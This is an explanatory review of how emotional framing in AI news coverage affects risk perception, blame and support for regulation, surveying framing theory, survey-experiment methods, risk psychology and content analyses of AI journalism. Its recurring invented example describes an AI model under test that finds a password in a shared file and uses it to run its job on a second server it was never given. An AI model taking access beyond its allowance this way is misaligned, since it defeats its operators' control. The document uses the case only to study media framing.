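# How emotional framing in AI journalism affects risk perception and support for regulation

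## What is affective framing, and how are its effects measured?

Affective framing means presenting a subject in a way that influences people, or is meant to, by evoking an emotion such as fear, hope or wonder. A reporter can present the same new artificial intelligence (AI) model as a threat, a marvel or office software. Researchers in communication, psychology and political science study whether such choices change how dangerous people think AI is, whom they hold responsible when it does harm, and what rules they want governments to make. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people read different versions of a text and then answer the same questions.

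An invented event will serve to introduce the terms. A company tests a new AI model by giving it a large file of customer records to clean up and a small computer to do it on. The computer runs out of memory. The model finds a password in a shared file, logs in to a second server and completes the job there. Engineers notice after forty minutes and cancel the password. Four reporters write it up:

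- Fearful: "An AI broke out of its test environment on Tuesday and ran unchecked on a company server for forty minutes. The next escape may not end so quietly."
- Wondering: "Short of memory and with no instructions for getting more, a new AI found a path its makers had never imagined, and did a week's work in forty minutes."
- Operational: "In a test on Tuesday, an AI model used a password from a shared file to run a data-cleaning job on a second server. The company had not restricted the password. Engineers cancelled it after forty minutes."
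- Humanizing: "The model got tired of its cramped quarters. It went looking for more room, spotted a password and decided that nobody would mind."

### Frames, emphasis and tone

Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a text need not do all four. In the fearful article, the problem is a system outside its bounds, and the system itself is the cause. The operational article instead traces the problem to a password that the company failed to restrict, and the remedy is nearly obvious.

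Entman thought that what a writer leaves out could guide an audience as much as anything on the page. The wondering article, for example, doesn't mention a password, so it gives the reader little reason to think of a security lapse. Entman also cautioned that a frame researchers detect in a text may not influence its readers, who bring their own mental categories to it. Counting alarming headlines therefore cannot show whether they affect readers.

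Each of the four articles reflects two kinds of choice by the writer. Emphasis framing is the choice of which facts to stress, such as the forty minutes without supervision or the week of work saved. Tone is the choice of how to word the same facts. For example, "broke out of its test environment" and "logged in to a second server" can describe the same login. The strictest form of this second choice is the equivalence frame, in which the wordings are interchangeable. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) illustrates it with a vote described as either two-thirds in favor or one-third against. Emotional wordings are rarely interchangeable in this strict sense, since "broke out" implies a barrier and "logged in" does not.

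Scholars disagree about how much of this counts as framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that Entman's definition is too loose to be useful. If two articles contain different facts, they argue, readers' opinions may differ because one article makes a better argument, which is ordinary persuasion rather than framing. They would prefer researchers to keep the information the same and vary only its presentation. McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022) reply in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* that different frames call for different facts. For example, a reporter who covers a protest as a policy debate will describe the policy, while one who covers it as a riot will report the number of arrests. Researchers who remove those facts to isolate the frame may underestimate its effects.

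Most studies have taken the second approach. Brugman reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames. Changing the emphasis of a realistic news article usually changes its tone too. This design is reasonable for studying how alarming coverage affects readers, but much less satisfactory for testing whether emotion caused the effect, because the alarming article also contains more alarming facts.

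Holding the facts constant between versions is hard because readers who learn one detail infer others, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. For example, readers who are told that a country is a democracy become more likely to picture it in Europe. Similarly, readers who are told that an AI "broke out" may suppose that it stole customer records. Researchers can check for this by asking about something that should not differ between the versions, such as whether the model deleted any files. If the group that read the fearful version says yes more often, the two versions have led readers to believe different facts.

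### Valence, discrete emotions and humanizing words

The simplest way to sort emotional coverage is by valence, meaning whether it presents its subject as good or bad. Risk frames, which stress the harms of AI, are negative, and progress frames, which stress its benefits, are positive. Many studies sort coverage only by valence.

Discrete emotions are finer: fear, anger, hope and wonder are separate feelings, and two with the same valence may lead to different opinions. A fifth reporter could write an angry article about the invented test, in which careless managers leave a password lying about and then let an untried system find it. That article is as negative as the fearful one, but it directs attention to the managers, where the fearful one directs it to whatever the model may do next. Nabi (2003), in *Exploring the framing effects of emotion*, went as far as to propose that emotions themselves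 serve as frames, because each makes some information easier to bring to mind and so steers the decision that follows. (How a feeling turns into an estimate of danger, for instance through the affect heuristic, is a separate problem.)

Researchers can separate the effect of an emotion from the effect of the frame by varying the two independently. *Emotional reactions to news coverage of medical errors* (Pang, 2018) did this with four groups of readers. The coverage was either episodic, about a single case, or thematic, about the wider context, and within each type it aimed to evoke either anger or fear. Designs like this are more informative than comparing one grim article with one cheerful one.

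The humanizing article differs from the other three in a way that has nothing to do with valence. It is an example of anthropomorphic description, wording that attributes human capacities to an AI system. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, separate this from anthropomorphism by design, where the builders give the system itself a human manner, such as a chatbot with a name and a friendly voice. They sort the wording into four overlapping categories:

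- words that make the system a thinker ("knows", "believes", "decides");
- words that make it an independent agent ("monitors", "chooses");
- biological metaphors ("neurons", "synapses");
- words that make it a party to a conversation (users "ask" it things and it "tells" them things).

Anthropomorphic description is a property of the text. It can lead to mind attribution, which is the reader's belief that the system really has intentions, memories or feelings, but a reader can also enjoy a sentence about a bored computer without believing that the computer is bored. Humanizing language can accompany different emotions. The model in the fourth article is somewhat endearing, while "broke out" in the fearful article also treats the system as an agent with a goal.

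Researchers who want to isolate humanizing language rewrite a passage and try to keep its substance. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took an article's statement that nobody understands "how they [language models] think and make the decisions they do" and replaced the quoted words with "the mechanisms behind them". In another pair, the humanizing text says that recommendation systems influence what people buy, while the plain text says that companies use the systems to do this. Removing human qualities from the machine often means putting a company back into the sentence, as it did here. The main complaint in Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* is that responsibility is harder to place if a system "decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed it.

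### What the questions ask about

After reading, respondents answer questions, and the choice of question matters as much as the choice of text. Five outcomes recur in research on AI. For the invented test, the questions might be:

| Outcome | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Risk perception | How likely is it that a system like this will cause serious harm, and how bad would the harm be? |
| Trust | Would you rely on this system for a task of your own? |
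| Blame | Who is most responsible for what happened? |
| Support for developing AI | Should companies go on building such systems? |
| Support for regulation | Should the government require safety tests, order a pause or ban such systems? |

A person's perception of risk and support for regulation can change independently. Suppose a woman reads the fearful article and her rating of the danger rises from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Her answer on regulation may stay the same because she thinks existing law already covers the case, doubts that the government would write good rules, or had already given the strongest support the scale allows. A man who reads the operational article may be no more worried than before, yet blame the company and favor a rule about passwords.

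People who fear AI may still not support new laws, and one probably important reason is that they think the present law is adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a network analysis of survey answers, places people's judgment of whether current European Union rules go far enough between their other attitudes and their support for legal requirements.

Each outcome also has several components. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment on text and pictures, measured opinion about developing, funding and banning AI, and a person could coherently oppose both public funding and a ban. For blame, Hou and colleagues had respondents rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself. Because ties weren't allowed, a respondent who moves the AI system up the ranking has to move another party down, even if they blame that party no less than before.

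### How a survey experiment works

Readers often misjudge whether an article changed their minds, and some would rather not admit it, so researchers use survey experiments instead of asking them directly. They randomly assign respondents to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political researchers, describes the difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the texts plus some random noise.

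An experiment can randomly assign paid online volunteers to groups without having randomly sampled them from the population. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, so the experiment gives a sound estimate for people like those volunteers. The estimate may not hold for the whole population, because random sampling is what makes respondents comparable with it.

Researchers measure a frame's effect by comparing readers' answers with a baseline, usually the answers of a control group. If the control group reads the operational article, the comparison estimates what fearful writing adds to the plain news. If the control group reads nothing, the estimate also includes the effect of the news itself. A study that compares only the fearful and wondering articles can show that their effects differ, but not which article changed readers' answers. Some researchers, including Hou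 and colleagues, also question people before and after they read and compare the changes.

### Reading a coefficient

Researchers usually report the result as a coefficient. Suppose that respondents rate their support for regulation from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and that the average is 4.6 among readers of the operational article and 5.0 among readers of the fearful one. The numbers are invented. A regression would summarize them as

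support = 4.6 + 0.4 × fearful,

where "fearful" is 1 for people who read the fearful article and 0 for the others. The coefficient is 0.4: on average, the fearful article raised support by four-tenths of one step on the scale. It does not mean that 40 percent of readers changed their minds, or that support rose by 40 percent. Perhaps everyone became slightly more favorable. Perhaps four readers in ten moved up one step and the rest stayed put, or a large group moved up while a smaller one recoiled.

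Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on how widely opinions vary anyway. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of answers, is 1.6 points, then 0.4 is a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether it is distinguishable from noise depends on the number of respondents. With 500 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.6. With 50 in each it would run from about −0.2 to 1.0, which is compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. A small study that finds "no significant effect" has often found out very little. (Some researchers report Bayes factors, which can count as evidence that an effect is absent.)

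A coefficient near zero can also occur when participants, including those in the control group, had already read many frightening articles about AI before the survey. EGAP calls this pretreatment.

### Safeguards, and the problem of mechanism

Comparing three emotional articles with the operational one on five outcomes takes fifteen comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no article had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent threshold would still be about 54 percent. Preregistration helps guard against this. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features: researchers specify their design and analysis in advance, post the plan before they observe the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. Readers can then see when a significant result was the only one among fifteen comparisons.

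A manipulation check tests whether the text had the effect the researchers intended. Without one, if an article meant to frighten readers leaves their opinions unchanged, researchers cannot tell whether fear has no bearing on those opinions or the article frightened nobody. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of factory robots that work beside people, participants rated the news articles on scales such as boring to interesting. Such ratings can show that readers noticed a difference between articles, but not that they felt one. Researchers could ask about feelings directly, but Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that the check can itself act as an intervention. A question about fear could plausibly strengthen the feeling or lead a respondent to discount it.

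The most ambitious claims concern mediation, the idea that a text changes an opinion by first changing something else. In *Causal Mechanisms*, Imai uses an experiment on immigration news to ask whether the coverage shaped opinion by making people anxious or by changing their beliefs. The standard calculation has two steps. Suppose a fearful article raises self-reported fear by 1.0 point, and among people who read the same article, each extra point of fear goes with 0.3 points more support for regulation. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, the part of the effect that supposedly runs through fear. If the total effect is 0.4, the remaining 0.1 is attributed to other routes.

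The second step is the weakest because researchers randomly assigned the article but not the fear. The most frightened readers may be those who already distrusted technology companies, and that distrust could explain both their fear and their support for regulation. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments cannot overcome certain threats of this kind. For firmer evidence, a researcher would have to vary the fear itself, for example by showing some respondents a frightening film clip on another subject before they read the operational article. The researcher would still have to assume that the clip changed only how afraid they were.

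## How do feelings become judgments of risk?

A reader who finishes the fearful article about the second server must then turn a feeling into a numerical risk rating on the survey. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how people do this. They developed most of them by studying nuclear power, terrorism and public health, before AI was a common subject of surveys. The accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations about AI news, and two of them contradict each other on how an angry article affects its readers.

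### Dread and the unknown

A technical risk assessment multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Members of the public also consider other factors, which the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues set out to measure in the 1970s. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes their 1978 study, in which respondents rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, whether it is chronic or catastrophic, and whether people dread it. Researchers who use this approach, called the psychometric paradigm, usually also ask how strictly the government should regulate each hazard, so they measure risk perception and support for regulation separately.

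Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method, to condense them into a few dimensions, and repeatedly found three: dread, the unknown, and the number of people exposed. Perceived risk is usually mapped on the first two. People tend to judge a hazard as riskier the more they dread it and the less familiar it is to them. In his review *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic presented this work as a way to anticipate public reactions and warned that policies made without understanding those reactions may fail.

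*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food-safety report, lists the factors in each dimension. People dread a hazard more if it seems uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic, unfair, hard to reduce or dangerous to future generations. A hazard counts as unknown if it is unfamiliar or unobservable, or if its consequences are delayed.

Different AI systems fall in different places on this map. A system that might escape human control and harm everyone has nearly every feature of dread, and it also scores high on the unknown because its makers cannot fully explain how it works. Exposure to a program that screens job applicants is involuntary and hard to observe, but far from catastrophic. An email filter scores low on both dread and the unknown, and many people may not think of it as a hazard at all. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived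 Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* raises this caveat about using the method on AI. Studies such as *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) use psychometric rating scales for AI, but a respondent's answer about "AI" in general must depend partly on which system comes to mind.

Reporters influence how readers judge risk through the examples and words they choose. In the fearful article, "ran unchecked" suggests a lack of control and "the next escape" hints at catastrophe. The operational article mentions a shared password, which makes the same event seem like a familiar office mistake.

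The psychometric evidence is correlational, however, and it compares hazards rather than articles. People rate dreaded technologies as risky, but this doesn't show that a paragraph that makes readers dread a technology more will also make them rate it as riskier. People can also dread an event intensely while considering it fairly unlikely, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as an example. An alarming article could similarly make an AI disaster seem worse without making it seem more probable, and a survey with questions only about probability would not detect the change.

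### The affect heuristic

People may also use a shortcut and judge risk by how much they like the thing in question. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed this to explain why people in earlier surveys tended to see technologies they considered more beneficial as safer. The pattern is odd because societies have little reason to permit an activity that is dangerous and useless, so actual risk and benefit probably tend to rise together. Alhakami and Slovic had found in 1994 that people who liked an activity rated its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse.

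That finding could also have a less emotional explanation. Respondents might have weighed the pros against the cons and reported the balance, whether they were asked about risk or benefit. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry have less opportunity to weigh pros and cons and should rely more on feeling. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. For each item, they calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfectly inverse one. The correlation averaged −0.12 among students with unlimited time and −0.37 among those under time pressure. However, the study was small, and the difference between the groups only approached significance when the researchers compared correlations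 within each student's ratings.

Their second experiment is closer to what happens when someone reads the news. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon read short passages that covered only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. A passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average perceived risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention its benefits.

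Individual answers were less consistent than these averages. The passages changed the intended rating in only half of the attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved in the opposite direction the rest of the time. Some students may also have relied on reasoning rather than feeling. The reassuring passage mentioned that federal regulators work at every nuclear plant, and a reader could infer that a government would make that effort only for something valuable.

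Suppose a woman with no firm opinion of AI reads that a new model has helped to find an antibiotic. The article does not discuss dangers, but it leaves her liking AI a little more. When asked how risky AI is, she relies on that feeling and gives a lower number than she would have the day before. A man who reads the fearful article about the server would rate AI as less useful because of his fear, even though the model in the story finished its work.

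*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* offers a partial test of the affect heuristic. About 1,150 Germans each read one positive or negative newspaper article about factory robots. Average perceived benefit was 64.8 percent of the scale after a positive article and 62.8 percent after a negative one. Perceived risk differed more, by 5.6 points. (The averages printed for risk are apparently safety scores, since they are higher after the positive articles.) Both differences fit the affect heuristic, but the articles also reported different facts. In one example, serious injuries fell by 30 percent in the positive version and rose by 30 percent in the negative one, so even an unemotional reader could have reason to rate the risk differently.

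Highly capable AI may not fit the heuristic well. A system that can get into servers it was never meant to use can presumably do a lot of valuable work too. Readers who reason this way would rate AI as both more dangerous and more useful after reading an alarming article.

### Fear and anger

The affect heuristic distinguishes only good feelings from bad ones. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that this is too coarse, because each emotion comes with its own way of judging a situation. Frightened people feel uncertain and unable to control events, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. According to their appraisal-tendency framework, people carry these impressions into their next judgment. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they reported that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people estimated risks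 optimistically and chose more boldly. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff tested this idea on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They published the results in 2003 as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. According to *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, from Carnegie Mellon News, respondents answered a first survey nine days after the attacks. Eight weeks later, the researchers showed them real television images and newspaper reports, randomly assigning half to material chosen to frighten them and half to material chosen to anger them. The material included a report on bioterrorism for fear and a report of some Arabs celebrating the attacks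 for anger, according to Vedantam (2003) in *More Afraid Than We Should Be*.

The frightened group estimated a higher risk of terrorism and planned more precautions than the angry group, but both groups were far too pessimistic. Vedantam reports that people in the surveys put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20 percent, and the average American's at 48 percent. Lerner pointed out that for even the lower figure to be right, there would have to be a September 11 "every day and then some". The angry group's estimates were therefore closer to the truth, but not because that group knew more.

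No group saw neutral news, so fear may have raised the estimates, anger may have lowered them, or both. The stories also differed in content, since a report on bioterrorism tells people about a way they might die and a report on celebrating crowds does not. But the researchers found the same pattern with emotions people already felt before seeing the clips, and Lerner and Keltner had found it in earlier studies.

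Policy preferences did not simply follow the estimates of risk. Fearful respondents tended to favor conciliatory policies, such as better relations with the Muslim world, while angry ones tended to favor measures such as deporting foreigners without valid visas. Anger also affects how people look for someone to blame. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, by Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, was part of the same national project and found that people primed to feel angry offered more causes for the attacks than those primed to feel sad.

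Stantcheva (2025) used videos to induce emotions in two nationwide online experiments in the United States. Negative emotions increased support for trade protection, immigration restrictions, redistribution and climate policy, and anger had a much larger effect than fear. None of these policies concerned AI. But if anger lowers people's estimates of danger while increasing their demand for government action, researchers who measured only risk perception in an AI survey would classify an article that angered readers as reassuring.

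The angry version of the server story blames careless managers. Its readers would probably blame the company more than readers of the fearful version, and expect fewer future disasters because they know whose fault it was and what to fix. They might prefer fines and legal liability, while frightened readers might prefer safety tests or a pause. Lerner and Keltner's framework would need separate predictions for hope and for awe, which has its own research literature.

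### Fear and the available remedy

Health campaigners have long used messages meant to frighten people, which psychologists call fear appeals. In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, the best-known explanation of when these appeals work, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

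*The Use of Social Networking Sites and Pro-Environmental Behaviors* summarizes Witte's distinction between two responses to a threat. People whose sense of efficacy exceeds their sense of risk try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. People whose sense of risk is greater try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. A more frightening message could then produce less action if it makes the threat seem larger without making the remedy seem any better.

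*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 independent samples and about 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that effect size, the average person who received a fear appeal would be at about the 61st percentile of those who did not.

The meta-analysis supports only part of Witte's account. Messages worked better when they included assurances of efficacy, as the model implies. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the stronger claim that frightening messages backfire without such assurances, and they identified no other circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for the old idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. Fear appeals worked better for actions people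 need to take only once than for repeated ones.

Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear directly. The pooled figure therefore shows the effect of frightening messages, but not whether fear caused it.

Climate communicators are among the main critics of frightening messages. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) studied how people respond to images of climate change and concluded that frightening images attract attention but generally fail to engage people personally. *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act* warns that strong fear can lead to denial, apathy and a belief that the problem is beyond anyone's control, especially if people hear nothing about what they can do.

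*The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* (Smith and Leiserowitz, 2013) bears more directly on regulation. It analyzes a survey of 1,001 American adults, who rated how strongly they felt various emotions about global warming and how much they supported nine policies, including limits on carbon dioxide and a higher gasoline tax. With the other emotions held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in worry was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in policy support. The corresponding figures were 0.19 for hope, 0.12 for interest, and −0.03, in effect zero, for fear.

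Worry and fear were closely correlated in the survey (0.67), so this result comes from comparing frightened people with equally worried people who were not frightened. The frightened people apparently did not support climate policy more. A frightening article could still raise support by making people worried. The survey also did not assign emotions at random, so people who already favored climate policy may have been more willing to report worry.

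The two literatures also measure different things. Most fear appeals in health concern something a person can do alone, whereas climate change, like advanced AI, calls for action by millions of people. Readers who fear losing control of AI cannot protect themselves individually, and the obvious remedy is a law. Efficacy then means believing that a rule would restrain AI companies, that other countries would not make it pointless, and that the reader's own support matters. An article that ends with "the next escape may not end so quietly" gives readers no reason to believe any of this. If Witte was right, adding two sentences about a workable testing requirement should increase the article's effect on support for regulation.

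### The social amplification of risk

The mechanisms so far concern one person and one message. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. One of their main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They wrote that radiation from the accident was unlikely to kill anyone, but that the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased public opposition to nuclear power.

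They borrowed their central metaphor from communications theory, in which a signal passes through a series of transmitters that strengthen some parts of it and weaken or drop others. For risk, the "amplification stations" include scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and a person's own friends. Kasperson and colleagues named four attributes of the information that may influence the result:

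- its volume, since repeated stories direct attention to a problem and bring earlier failures to mind, whether or not the stories are accurate;
- the degree to which experts dispute it, which makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard;
- how far it is dramatized, as in the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the Chernobyl reactor accident;
- its symbolic associations, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy.

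People's alarm also depends on what an event seems to foretell, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause a great deal of alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. The invented server incident harmed nobody, but its signal value would be high. An advocacy group might cite the reports, a legislator might call a hearing, and reporters would then cover the hearing. By that point, a newspaper reader could be reacting mainly to the legislator's alarm.

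Effects can also spread to parties who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers of the same cheese at first celebrated, but they lost customers too when worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter. A failure at one AI company could damage trust in its competitors in the same way. Public concern about a serious risk can also be attenuated. Kasperson and colleagues gave radon in homes and driving without seat belts as examples of serious risks that the public largely ignores. In AI, routine errors by automated systems might be ignored in the same way.

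Feelings also shape how officials judge risk. In 1984, amid intense public concern about chemicals in food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It concentrated on food and water, although it knew that emissions from leaded gasoline were another significant source of exposure. News coverage could therefore lead to AI rules by changing what officials work on, even if few members of the public change their minds.

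Social amplification is broader than the other explanations and harder to test. Kasperson and colleagues offered a framework rather than a finished theory, and left open whether it would predict specific public responses. Anyone can call a large reaction amplification and a small one attenuation after the fact. To test the framework, a researcher needs an estimate of how large the reaction should have been, and the experts who would supply that estimate for advanced AI disagree widely.

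### Predictions for AI coverage

Each account implies something specific about AI news, and for each there is a result that would count against it.

| Account | Expected effect of AI coverage | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and the unknown | Stories of uncontrollable or unfamiliar failures raise perceived risk more than stories of familiar failures that do equal harm | Both raise it equally |
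| Affect heuristic | A story about benefits alone lowers perceived risk, and a story about risks alone lowers perceived benefit | The quality that the story omits does not change, or risk and benefit rise together |
| Appraisal tendencies | An angry story leads to lower estimates of risk than a fearful one, and to more blame | Angry and fearful stories have the same effects |
| Fear appeals | An alarming story raises support for a rule more if it also explains why the rule would work | The explanation makes no difference |
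| Social amplification | Public concern and official action follow the volume and drama of coverage more closely than the harm done | Concern follows the harm, however much coverage there is |

Angry stories are the most useful test because the affect heuristic and the appraisal-tendency framework predict opposite effects. Under the affect heuristic, people consult only whether they feel good or bad about AI, so an angry story should make AI seem riskier than plain news does, because anger is unpleasant. The appraisal-tendency framework predicts that the story should make AI seem less risky, because anger brings a sense of certainty and control. Comparing one positive article with one negative article cannot show which prediction is right. We can also learn little about amplification from an experiment in which each person reads a single article, because amplification happens over weeks of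 coverage and through people who never read the original story.

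## How emotional is AI news, and how often does it humanize models?

These predictions matter outside the laboratory only if reporters publish fearful, angry or hopeful stories about AI. Researchers check this through content analysis, in which they collect a large set of articles (a corpus) and count features of the text under fixed rules. Some use human coders, some count words from a list, and some now run every article through a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots).

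### The cautionary bias of North American news

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Twelve news organizations, including The New York Times, China Daily, The Times of India and Al Jazeera English, published them between January 2022 and September 2024. Of the articles, 8,924 are about AI. The other 4,000 serve as a comparison. They mention AI in passing or matched the search by accident, as articles about Air India did.

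Piper and Pearman identified each article's "story moral", the lesson it conveys. They gave the text to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked each to state the moral in one sentence. Each model then reduced its sentence to one to three keywords. For the invented server incident, the fearful article might yield "Powerful machines need constant supervision" and the keywords "caution" and "safety". The wondering article might yield "Machines can find solutions that people overlook" and the keyword "innovation". Human raters checked the keywords for 100 real articles and found 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

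The researchers sorted common keywords into thirteen that indicate a caution narrative, including "risk", "privacy" and "fairness", and ten that indicate an innovation narrative, including "growth" and "progress". North American articles about AI had caution keywords more often than articles from the other regions, by 15.1 percentage points. This difference is the "cautionary bias" in the paper's subtitle.

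"Bias" here means a difference between regions, not that North American reporters exaggerate the danger. Showing exaggeration would require an independent estimate of how dangerous AI is. An article could also count as cautionary without expressing fear. "Trust" and "transparency" are caution keywords, so the count could include an article that praises a company for publishing its safety tests.

North American reporters may be especially worried about AI, or they may write gloomily about everything. To find out which, Piper and Pearman had the models rate each article as positive, neutral or negative, and estimated how often articles of each kind were negative:

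| | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from elsewhere, but less likely to be negative than North American articles on other subjects. When the researchers adjusted for these negativity ratings, the regional gap in caution keywords shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They concluded that the caution mostly goes with broader negativity in North American news.

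This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. Under the published instructions, the models rate how positively a story represents AI. That makes little sense for a story about an airline, so the ratings of the comparison articles may not capture their general tone. An article may also get a negative rating because it warns about AI, in which case adjusting for the rating removes some of the caution the researchers set out to explain.

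The results also depend on which language model labels the articles. Under one version of the instructions, the published regression implies that a North American article about AI had about a 65 percent chance of getting a caution keyword from Gemini and a 48 percent chance from GPT-4o. That difference is larger than the gap between regions. Piper and Pearman found some regional gap with both models, so the gap is probably real, but the exact percentage of "cautionary" articles deserves little weight.

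### From optimism to warnings

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews older studies of AI coverage and reports that most found a positive framing overall. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017), relying mainly on The New York Times, found that discussion of AI had become much more optimistic since 2010. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues (2019) also found mostly positive coverage in American newspapers. However, Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman counted emotional words in 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over eleven years and found that the tone grew gradually more negative during the 2010s.

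Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The sites published an average of 132 such articles a month before the launch and 842 a month afterwards.

Software then sorted the 49,120 sentences about AI by the type of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. (Linguists call these types semantic frames, but Entman uses "frame" in a different sense.) The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Warnings tripled as a share of all the situations the software identified.

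Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. Before the launch, one reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the sentences and the other in 31 percent. Afterwards, the figures were 64 and 67.5 percent. In the remaining sentences, AI protected people from some other danger, or there was no clear risk. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud and cheating on exams, but unspecified threats from AI also became about twice as common.

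Some of this alarm probably came from the people reporters quoted. Sentences reporting what someone said became more common after the launch, as did mentions of executives and political leaders. An accurate, neutrally worded report that an expert warned of disaster may frighten readers just as much as a warning from the reporter would.

Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) studied 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. According to Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Roe and Perkins found sensationalism but thought the coverage was too varied to sort into positive and negative.

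Most of these collections end in 2023 or 2024, so they don't include current reporting, such as television news from September 2026. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 percent of The Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with an especially sharp rise after 2022. These figures measure how much the newspaper covers AI risk, not how emotional the coverage is.

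### Why studies of tone disagree

Sanguinetti and Palomo analyzed 1,682 headlines about AI published between June 2022 and May 2023 in ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of five countries. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones throughout, but after the launch of ChatGPT, positive sentiment fell by 26 percent and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent. Describing the tone of this coverage accurately therefore requires reporting both the overall balance and how it changed.

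Sanguinetti and Palomo doubted that a positive–negative scale was the right measure. Their example was a headline from El País, "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", which even a human reader would find hard to classify. They instead built an index of "AI anxiety", the unease that a headline conveys when it presents AI as a sort of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of people. The index combines nine features of each headline into a score from 0 to 10. A headline scores higher if, for example, AI is the grammatical subject, the verb describes a human action, the text refers to the future or to uncertainty, or it contains few names of real people and places.

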